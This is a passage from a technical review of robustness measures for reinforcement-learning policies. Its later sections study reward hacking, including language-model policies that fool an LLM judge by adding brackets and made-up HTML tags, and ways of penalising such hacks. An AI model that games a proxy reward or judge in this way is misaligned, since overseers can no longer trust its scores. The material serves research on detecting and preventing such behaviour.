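All these experiments measured deployed return in the training simulator with one or two known settings changed. *Crossing the Gap* (Valassakis, Ding and Johns, 2020) criticises this practice in research on transfer to real robots, arguing that methods tested only from one simulated environment to another bypass the real problem. Changing the torso mass cannot reveal a fault that the original and altered simulators share, such as Habitat's slippery walls.

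### Ranking finished policies for a real humanoid

Khor and Weng compared rankings on hardware. They were interested in the stage after training has mostly stopped improving a policy, when the reward goes up and down within a narrow band for thousands of iterations. This leaves the engineer with many saved versions of the policy and no clear reason to prefer one. According to Khor and Weng, engineers usually try several on the robot and keep whichever works. Policies from this stage suit a direct test well because many have similar simulated rewards.

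They trained walking policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, from two random seeds in a simulator called Isaac Gym, and evaluated saved versions in MuJoCo and on the robot. For each policy, they recorded how often the simulated robot was in each state, giving frequencies q(s). They then looked for the frequencies ρ(s) with the lowest average reward, subject to

Σ ρ(s)²/q(s) − 1 ≤ k

where k acts as the radius. (This limit also keeps the KL divergence between ρ and q at or below k.) The calculation uses only the recorded rewards of the policy itself, so no neighbouring policy ever runs.

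If no state's frequency would have to fall below zero, the answer has a simple form:

worst-case score = average reward − √k · standard deviation of the reward

The standard deviation is taken over the states the robot visits, so the score favours policies whose reward stays steady from moment to moment. Suppose policy A has an average reward of 1.00 with a standard deviation of 0.20, and policy B has an average of 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.10. At k = 0.25, both score 0.90, and at slightly higher values of k, B ranks first. Steadiness in simulation may well be a sign that a policy will work on the robot, but it is different from having nearby policies that perform well.

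For the 13 policies stepping in place, the worst-case score had its highest rank correlation with real performance, 0.55, at k = 2.5. The reward recorded during training had a negative correlation. With only 13 policies, a correlation of 0.55 or stronger, positive or negative, would occur by chance about 5 per cent of the time at a single value of k. The chance is higher when the best of several values is picked, as it was here.

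One comparison in this experiment is closer to W than the main score is. For each policy, Khor and Weng trained an attacker that pushed on the simulated robot's joints and limbs with forces up to a fixed limit. A force on a joint acts much like an error in the motor command, so the attacked reward resembles a worst case over disturbed actions. The attacked reward ranked the real policies slightly worse than the undisturbed simulation did, and both correlations were below 0.25. The attacker drove the robot into states quite unlike those on the real machine and, as a trained network, may also have missed the worst disturbances. Still, this is the most relevant hardware result here on whether W ranks policies better than nominal return, and it is unfavourable to W.

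A second experiment put five policies on a rough floor of foam pads, baseballs and frisbees. The simulation replaced these objects with forces of up to 20 newtons on the ankles and feet. With a reward that combined stability, posture and efficiency, the simulated ranking already matched the real one perfectly, so the worst-case score could not improve it. Khor and Weng then switched to a reward for stability alone, and the correlation between simulated and real rankings fell to −0.3. Worst-case scores calculated from the disturbed simulation raised it to as much as 0.9, and scores from an undisturbed simulation raised it to 0.3.

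With five policies, a correlation of 0.9 means that the ranking is right except for one swapped pair of neighbours. A random ranking does at least that well in 5 of 120 cases and reaches 0.3 or more in 41, about a third. The 0.9 is again the best result from several values of k, and it came from the less realistic simulation. Khor and Weng explain that the random pushes there moved the joints through a much wider and less regular range than the real floor did. A closer match to the real states is therefore probably not why the worst-case score worked in that simulation.

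### Was the worst case closer to reality?

Khor and Weng's theorem depends on the claim that the worst-case score is closer to the real average reward than the simulated average is. The half-loss condition for W applies here too, so the claim is false when the robot does at least as well in reality as in simulation. For example, if the simulated average is 0.80 and the worst-case score is 0.60, the real average must be below 0.70 for the claim to be true.

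The claim that the ranking can't get worse at any k is also false. Suppose the reward is 1 when the robot is upright and 0 when it has fallen, and the robot has fallen in 10 per cent of simulated states under one policy and 20 per cent under another. At k = 2.5, the worst-case frequencies of falling rise to 57 and 83 per cent, so the scores are 0.43 and 0.17 and the order is unchanged. At k = 9, the limit is loose enough for both worst-case frequencies to reach 100 per cent. Both policies then score 0, so the estimate no longer separates two policies that the simulation had ranked correctly.

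Khor and Weng report rank correlations but not the size of the errors, so their experiments don't show which score was closer to real performance. After plotting the distributions for one policy, they acknowledge that reweighting does not necessarily move the simulated distribution closer to the real one, and they attribute the better rankings to lower variance instead. Their results are therefore consistent with a score that ranks policies usefully but estimates their rewards badly.

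### Wide neighbourhoods and changed tasks

*Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* measures actual neighbourhoods of policies. It perturbs copies of a policy and finds the size of perturbation at which half of them fail, rather than measuring how the worst copy performs. A copy fails if it keeps less than half of the possible improvement over an untrained network. Each layer of weights is perturbed in proportion to its size, which avoids the problem of equivalent networks with different weights.

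Evolution strategies produced wider neighbourhoods than PPO in all 13 settings where the study used this measure, with a median ratio of 3.9. The average ratio was 34 for balancing a pole, 5.6 for finding a goal in a room, 3.8 for swinging up a two-link pendulum and 2.7 for driving an underpowered car up a hill.

The study then changed the task repeatedly during training without signalling the change. It shifted the observations, altered physical properties such as the length of the pole, or reversed the order of the actions. The return right after a change, before any further training, simulates deployed return. Evolution strategies had the highest return at this point in 10 of 14 settings, and in 8 of them the advantage over every reinforcement learning method was statistically significant.

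The method with the widest neighbourhoods thus usually coped best with a change. But the handful of training methods compared also differ in many other ways, and the study does not report how well width predicts this return across individual policies. It does report a rank correlation of 0.77 between a different predictor and outcome. The predictor is the shared neighbourhood, the fraction of 64 perturbed copies that solve both the current task and the next one. The outcome is the average return at the end of training on each task, minus the return that later training destroys. The correlation stayed above 0.7 when the perturbations were about three times smaller or larger.

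Some settings are easier than others for every method, which could produce a correlation by itself. To check this, the study shuffled the shared neighbourhoods among the methods within each setting. Almost none of the 20,000 shuffles gave a correlation as strong as the observed one, so the correlation also holds among methods tested on the same tasks.

However, a designer can calculate the shared neighbourhood only by running the perturbed copies on the new task. Someone who could do that before deployment could also run the original policy on that task and measure its return directly. The correlation therefore helps explain why some methods forget less, but it doesn't show that a score from the old task alone can predict performance on a new one.

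In several cases, the width of a policy's neighbourhood did not predict how well the method performed. When the order of the actions was reversed for the pendulum and the car, evolution strategies learned only one of the two orders, although their neighbourhoods were 4.7 and 2.9 times as wide as PPO's. No small neighbourhood contains such a change, as in Desai and colleagues' toy problem with two swapped actions. In a set of physics puzzles called Kinetix, the next level might need an entirely different machine, and no method transferred to a level it had not seen. Perturbed policies from evolution strategies and PPO failed their level about equally often, and those from a genetic algorithm failed more often, yet both evolutionary methods learned the levels better than the reinforcement learning methods did.

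On HalfCheetah, choosing the policy with the wider neighbourhood would have meant accepting a lower return. Evolution strategies had somewhat wider neighbourhoods than PPO, measured by changes in actions, but the reinforcement learning methods reached higher returns even when the task never changed. The study suggests that good gaits on HalfCheetah are narrow peaks, which gradient methods can climb and evolution strategies smooth over. In Lee and Yoon's experiments on a version of the same robot, however, the flatter policies had higher nominal returns. So flatness and nominal return can go together or conflict on similar tasks, depending on how training finds the flat region.

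### Worst-case controllers on real machines

*Continuous-Time Fitted Value Iteration for Robust Policies* (Lutter, Belousov and colleagues, 2021) makes a cleaner comparison than most, because it calculates controllers with and without an adversary by otherwise similar methods. Controllers calculated in simulation succeeded on two real machines, a cart that must balance a pole and a Furuta pendulum, in which a rotating arm swings a hinged rod upright. When Lutter and colleagues changed the pendulum's masses, the robust controller held up better than both the ordinary one and a policy from deep reinforcement learning.

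Lutter and colleagues' hardware experiments are evidence that planning for the worst case can help, though only part of that evidence concerns nearby policies. They define four adversaries, which disturb the state, the action, the observation or the model's physical parameters. Only the action adversary corresponds directly to a neighbourhood of policies. They keep the four separate because a single adversary that could imitate all of them would make the controller too cautious.

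Delay is not among the four, and a controller that resists pushes well can be especially vulnerable to it. Suppose a cart is x centimetres from its target, and at each step the motor moves it back by a fraction g of that distance. A push then shifts it by up to 1 centimetre. A stiff controller with g = 1 keeps the cart within 1 centimetre of the target, while a gentle one with g = 0.25 may let it drift up to 4 centimetres. If the motor responds to the position one step earlier, the cart's next position is

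x(next) = x(now) − g · x(previous) + push

The gentle controller still settles and keeps the cart within 4 centimetres of the target, but the stiff one never settles. Without any pushes, a cart that starts 1 centimetre off cycles forever through the positions 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, and pushes timed to this cycle can drive it any distance from the target.

The stiff controller scores better on both the nominal return and the worst case over pushes, so neither measure predicts the problem caused by the delay. The delay shifts the motor's commands by more than the pushes do, which takes the behaviour outside the neighbourhood. Similarly, Lutter and colleagues note that their controllers become unstable if the time between actions is too long. They consider a rate above 100 actions per second fast enough for most real robots.

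Averaging over disturbances has also done well on hardware. Valassakis and colleagues compared several ways of preparing a simulated policy for a real robot arm that had to reach for a target, push an object and slide one. The usual approach randomises the simulator's physical settings, which meant choosing ranges for 31 to 67 of them, depending on the task. A much simpler approach leaves those settings alone and applies random forces to the moving parts, which meant choosing only 7 to 13 ranges. The random forces worked at least as well as the full randomisation, and as well as more complex methods that tried to adapt to the real dynamics during a run.

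The forces averaged zero, and nobody searched for the most damaging ones, so this training resembles the neighbourhood average more than W. The comparison does not show that the average is better than W, because none of the methods trained against an adversary. Valassakis and colleagues also allowed at most two rounds of adjustment after trying a policy on the robot, which favoured simple methods. A worst-case method with only a radius to set might do well too, if two rounds were enough to find a good one.

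## Does the estimate help when the reward itself is wrong?

A faulty reward can mislead a designer even when the simulator is perfect. A policy trained on a proxy reward, one that differs from what the designer wants, may learn to score well in a way that nobody intended, which researchers call reward hacking. W is of limited use here because the same proxy reward scores every neighbour. A mistake in the proxy that raises the returns of a policy and all its neighbours also raises W, so W can expose the mistake only if some neighbour within the radius does not benefit from it.

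Suppose a cleaning robot earns a point for every minute in which its camera sees no dirt. It can earn points by cleaning the floor, by parking at the exact angle where sunlight from a mirror blinds the camera, or by parking in front of a blank wall. The neighbourhood contains every policy whose heading is off by up to 5 degrees. A small turn away from the mirror brings the dirty floor back into view, but a robot facing the wall still sees no dirt after a small turn.

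| Policy | Proxy return | W | Minutes the floor is clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the floor | 80 | 70 | 80 |
| Face the mirror | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Face the wall | 95 | 95 | 0 |

The mirror is a narrow false peak with the highest proxy return, and the wall is a broad one with the highest W, so the floor stays dirty whichever measure a designer uses. W ranks cleaning above a hack only if the hack loses more return than cleaning does across nearby policies, by a margin larger than the hack's lead in proxy return. The mirror leads by 20 but loses 50 more, so it ranks below cleaning, while the wall leads by 15 and loses 10 less, so it ranks above. Even for the mirror, W is a poor estimate, because it is 40 and the true value is zero.

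### Penalising steepness in language models

Ackermann and colleagues argue that reward hacks in language models are often narrow peaks. In their setting, the state is a prompt and the action is the whole reply, so each run has a single step. The proxy reward may come from a reward model (a network trained on people's choices between pairs of replies), from a fixed rule such as checking the final answer, or from a second language model acting as a judge. The usual protection is a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's reply probabilities move away from those of the starting model. Ackermann and colleagues use gradient regularisation instead, which maximises

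J(θ) − c · ‖gradient of J at θ‖²

where J is the proxy return, θ is the policy's weights and c sets the strength of the penalty. At a small radius, this penalty favours policies with a small J − W, much as Lee and Yoon's sharpness-aware training does. For the mathematics tasks, Ackermann and colleagues chose settings that make their update the same as Lee and Yoon's, apart from the length of the step to the nearby weights.

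Their theoretical argument connects flatness to the accuracy of the proxy. The penalty steers training towards maxima that are flat in weight space. Flatness in weight space then limits how steeply the proxy can change with the action. This step adapts Lee and Yoon's proposition and adds the assumption that some weight change can shift the action in any direction, although it still uses the largest scaling factor where a guarantee needs the smallest. If the proxy's slope changes by at most β per unit of distance, and the average reward falls by at most h when the action shifts by up to D, then the slope of that average is at most

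h/D + βD/2

because a steeper slope would cause a larger fall somewhere within D. A further term allows for the randomness in the policy's actions.

The last step shows that a steep proxy must be wrong if the true reward is gentle. Suppose the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. Two replies within a distance δ of each other then differ in true reward by at most Lδ. If the proxy's rewards for them differ by more than some K, and K is larger than Lδ, the proxy exaggerates the difference. Ackermann and colleagues measure the proxy's accuracy with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that people prefer one reply to another as

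σ(difference in reward), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

They prove that the proxy's prediction loss exceeds that of the true reward by at least

2 · (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P

where P is the probability that two replies drawn from the policy are such a pair. With K = 2, Lδ = 0.5 and P = 0.1, the excess is at least 0.013. For comparison, guessing at random gives a loss of 0.69.

This proves that steep regions contain errors, but not that flat regions are free of them. Moving to a flatter region lowers P and therefore the minimum possible error, but the actual error may stay the same. A reward model that gives slightly more reward for every extra sentence has no steep regions and is still wrong. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method might favour flat but incorrect maxima, and that a low gradient would then be misleading. They did not see this in their experiments.

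The smoothness assumptions fit language models poorly. The proof requires continuous actions with normally distributed noise, whereas a language model picks words from a list. The proof also requires a distance between replies under which the true reward changes gradually. A distance based on meaning might work for summaries, but in arithmetic, changing one digit of the answer can reduce the score from full marks to zero, so an accurate reward has to change sharply between similar replies.

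### The comparison with a KL penalty

One experiment measured a quantity close to J − W. Ackermann and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, using a larger reward model in place of true human preferences. At each checkpoint they perturbed the weights at random 32 times and recorded the largest fall in proxy return. They also reset the KL penalty's reference policy to the current policy at regular intervals. Late in each interval, the gradient, the largest fall and the error of the training reward model declined together. This supports the theory, although 32 random perturbations of a billion weights would almost certainly miss the worst direction. The three quantities may also have declined together because training was settling, without directly affecting each other.

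Moving the reference point raised the first model's win rate against the reference summaries, as scored by the larger reward model, from 62.2 to 78.1 per cent. It also raised the win rate for two of the three other models, but the fourth model's fell slightly, from 82.5 to 82.0 per cent. Neither a weaker KL penalty nor one that weakened during training matched the first model's gain.

The main experiments used the explicit gradient penalty on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. For AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, the table gives the percentage of replies that the language model GPT-4.1 Nano preferred to reference replies. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it gives the percentage of correct answers.

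| Task and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| GSM8K, fixed rule, 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| GSM8K, fixed rule, 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| GSM8K, model as judge, 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
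| GSM8K, model as judge, 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The gradient penalty gave the best result in every row. Reward hacking was clearest in the two rows with a judge, a small language model that saw the correct answer and scored each reply from 1 to 5. Without a penalty, the policies learned to fool the judge by adding extra brackets and made-up HTML tags. For the smaller model, the judge's scores rose sharply while real accuracy fell, and the gradient grew as the hacking began. Unlike in Lee and Yoon's experiments, where policies with higher nominal return were also flatter, here the proxy return was misleading and steepness was a warning sign.

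The comparison with the KL penalty is fairer on AlpacaFarm, where Ackermann and colleagues searched for a good strength for each penalty, than on GSM8K, where they reused conservative values for both. On AlpacaFarm, GPT-4.1 Nano also supplied the preferences used to train the reward model, so the "true" reward there comes from another model. They repeated the procedure for the 1.5B model with new reward models, and the gradient penalty's advantage was largest when the reward model was weak. With the most accurate reward model, moving the reference point worked slightly better.

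The two penalties should protect against different mistakes. A KL penalty discourages any hack that is far from the starting model, however broad the false peak, but it also discourages good policies that are equally far away. A gradient penalty lets the policy move far from the starting model but discourages it from entering steep regions. It should do little against broad hacks, so its success suggests that many of the hacks in these tasks were narrow. None of the experiments compared W with true reward across a set of finished policies.

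### Flattened rewards for image generators

Kim and Sim, in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, use a worst case explicitly. Diffusion models make an image by removing noise step by step, and developers often fine-tune them against a reward model trained on human ratings. Kim and Sim compare reward hacking to adversarial attacks, where an almost invisible change to a picture changes a classifier's answer. They replace the reward of an image with the lowest reward found nearby, in two ways:

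- **Image space:** the lowest reward over all images within a distance ρ of the generated one.
- **Weight space:** the lowest reward over images from generators whose weights lie within a chosen distance of the current ones.

If we treat the image as the action, the image-space score resembles a worst case over disturbed actions. The weight-space score is nearly W for a ball around the weights, but its formula takes the minimum separately for each prompt and starting noise before averaging. The score can therefore be lower than W, since a different neighbour may be worst for each prompt. As in most sharpness-aware methods, a single gradient step approximates the full search.

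Kim and Sim fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the reward model HPSv2 and tracked the gap between each image's reward and the lowest reward nearby. Larger gaps went with lower scores from two other reward models, with correlations of −0.802 for PickScore and −0.669 for ImageReward. This is direct evidence that the gap is related to errors in the reward. However, the measurements come from one fine-tuning experiment, where many quantities change together over time. The other two reward models were also trained on human ratings and may share some of HPSv2's mistakes. Kim and Sim don't report how well the lowest nearby reward itself, or the ordinary reward, predicted the other scores.

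Flattening both spaces improved nearly every fine-tuning method tested. With AlignProp, one of these methods, ordinary fine-tuning raised the score on HPSv2.1, a version of the training reward, from 23.57 to 24.93, but lowered PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21. With flattening, HPSv2.1 rose to 32.02 and PickScore to 21.53. Because flattening also improved the training reward, this result has the same ambiguity as Lee and Yoon's experiments. On the larger model Stable Diffusion 3, ordinary fine-tuning lowered PickScore slightly, and flattening only restored it to about its original level, 22.41 against 22.40.

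The appendix to *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) compares image-space and weight-space flattening. With AlignProp, the HPSv2.1 score was 30.98 with image-space flattening alone, 31.56 with weight-space flattening alone and 32.02 with both. According to the text, each kind improved every score, but with another method, DRTune, either kind alone lowered PickScore from 21.91 to 21.83. In a study with 17 people, the flattened models' images won between 57 and 68 per cent of comparisons. Kim and Sim describe this study as too small for definite conclusions.

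### Are reward hacks more fragile than honest policies?

The case for using W against reward hacking depends on hacks being more fragile than honest policies. Some people hope evolution strategies will hack less than ordinary reinforcement learning, because averaging over perturbed copies of a policy should favour broad peaks in return.

The estimate may not help in this case. When the perturbations are small, an evolution strategy estimates nearly the same gradient as an ordinary method, so it may well find the same hacks. A rare hack can also pull the search towards it. If one copy in 1,000 earns 100 and the rest earn 1, the update moves the weights towards that copy, and later copies are more likely to find the hack again. More fundamentally, whether a solution is a hack depends on what the designer wanted, which the reward function does not record. It would be a coincidence if this always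 matched a geometric property such as sensitivity to small changes in the weights.

Familiar examples of bad incentives look like broad peaks, where similar policies also earn a high reward. A commenter on *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, a post about optimising an imperfect measure, recalls the bounty that British officials offered for dead snakes, which led people to farm them. Similarly, Soviet factories made huge numbers of tiny, useless nails because their targets counted nails. A slightly larger or smaller snake farm is still profitable, so a worst case over similar farms would not reveal the problem.

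The commenter argues that such proxies fail because they stop tracking the goal altogether in some situations, not because they are slightly inaccurate everywhere. Slight inaccuracy does little harm. Write J for the proxy return and J* for the true return, and suppose they never differ by more than ε. If a has the highest proxy return and b has the highest true return, then

J*(a) ≥ J(a) − ε ≥ J(b) − ε ≥ J*(b) − 2ε

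so the designer loses at most 2ε. Serious harm requires a large error somewhere, and nothing in this argument makes a large error narrow.

A policy that exploits a flawed reward can lie close in weight space to one that does the intended task. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) describes a method that starts from a trained network and changes its weights in directions where the reward barely curves, to find policies that behave differently but get about as much reward. One test used a simple boat race in which arrow tiles give a reward meant to encourage clockwise laps. The starting policy followed the track, but the three policies that differed most from it stepped on and off a single arrow tile, collecting the reward without making progress.

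A hack within the radius does not lower the honest policy's worst-case return, W, if the proxy reward scores both equally highly. The test shows that a policy can change from honest to hacking without a drop in proxy reward along the way. It cannot show how common this is, because the search is designed to follow directions in which the reward stays nearly constant, and so would miss hacks on isolated peaks.

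The designer can guard against a broad false peak by varying the reward instead of the policy. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, look for the smallest change in the reward model's parameters that would reverse the sign of a reply's advantage, so that training would discourage the reply instead of encouraging it. Their method beat the alternatives in most of their tests on summaries and general instructions. In the robot example, another equally plausible reward model might give the wall no points. Varying the robot's heading could not reveal that possibility. But the plausible reward models must include one that scores the wall correctly, just as a robust MDP must include the rotten board.

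*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* takes a similar approach. It assumes a limit on how far apart the proxy and true rewards can be, measured by the angle between them, and stops training as soon as the return might be falling under some reward within that limit. If the limit is correct, this guarantees that the true return does not fall, but training may stop so early that it gives up a lot of reward. The limit is also hard to estimate.

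### When the simpler policy has more room around it

A policy may also be robust because it is simple, and the simple policy may be the wrong one. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, study this using the local learning coefficient, written λ. It describes how much of the nearby weight space performs almost as well as the policy itself. Regret is again the shortfall from the best possible return. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby weights whose regret is within ε of the policy's, then for small ε, apart from a logarithmic factor,

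V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ

For a policy with two weights, w₁ and w₂, a regret of w₁² gives a coefficient λ of 1/2 because the second weight doesn't matter. Making the regret tolerance 100 times smaller then leaves a tenth of the volume. If regret is w₁² + w₂², λ is 1 and the same change leaves a hundredth. A lower λ therefore means that more of the nearby weights keep regret within a small tolerance, and Elliott and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the policy is simpler.

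Their theory concerns an idealised learner that spreads probability over all possible weights and updates it after each run. After n runs, a region's share of the probability depends mainly on

n · G + λ · log n

where G is the regret in that region, and lower totals get more probability. Compare a simple policy with a better but more complex one. Let δG be the extra regret of the simple policy and δλ the extra coefficient of the complex one. The simple policy's total is higher by n · δG and lower by δλ · log n, so the two are equal at a number of runs n* that satisfies

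n*/log n* = δλ/δG

The learner favours the simple policy at first and switches to the better one after enough runs. With δλ = 98 and δG = 0.1, the switch comes at about 8,900 runs. If the simple policy is only 0.01 worse (δG = 0.01), the switch comes at about 114,000, so a simple policy that is nearly as good can stay favoured for a long time. The theory requires that no possible run beats the best expected return from its starting state, which holds in deterministic problems with an optimal policy. It is still an open question how closely ordinary gradient training follows this learner, so Elliott and colleagues tested the prediction by experiment.

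The researchers trained a network to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In the main setting, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about 40 per cent of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. Training had three phases, with long plateaus and sudden changes between them. The table gives the average estimated coefficient over 25 networks.

| Phase | Behaviour | Average coefficient |
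|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Heads for the cheese wherever it is | 329 |

The coefficient rose at each change while regret fell. The policies with the most room around them favoured the corner, and only the last policy always went to the cheese. The coefficient drifted down during the second half of the final phase although behaviour hardly changed, so the coefficient depends partly on how the weights represent a policy.

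The reward in this experiment was right, and regret ranked the three phases correctly. But Elliott and colleagues suggest that the same preference for simplicity contributes to reward hacking. They cite reward models that learned to score longer replies or lists more highly, simple patterns that only partly correspond to quality. These may be examples of the flat but incorrect maxima that Ackermann and colleagues had not encountered.

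The local learning coefficient measures volume, not a worst case, and the two can rank policies differently. If regret is 1,000w₁², λ is still 1/2, so by this measure the policy has a larger volume of low-regret policies around it than one with regret w₁² + w₂². Yet within a radius of 0.1, the highest regret is 10 for the first policy and 0.01 for the second. The gridworld results are therefore a reason not to assume that a robust policy is the right one, but they do not test W.

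W can fail in this way in a variation on the same task. Suppose the cheese is always in the corner during training. A policy that seeks the corner and one that seeks the cheese can then take the same action in every state of the model. They have the same nominal return, and the same W if an opponent disturbs their actions, because both send the mouse back towards the corner from wherever it ends up. According to Elliott and colleagues, networks trained in this way learn to seek the corner and keep going there when the cheese is somewhere else.
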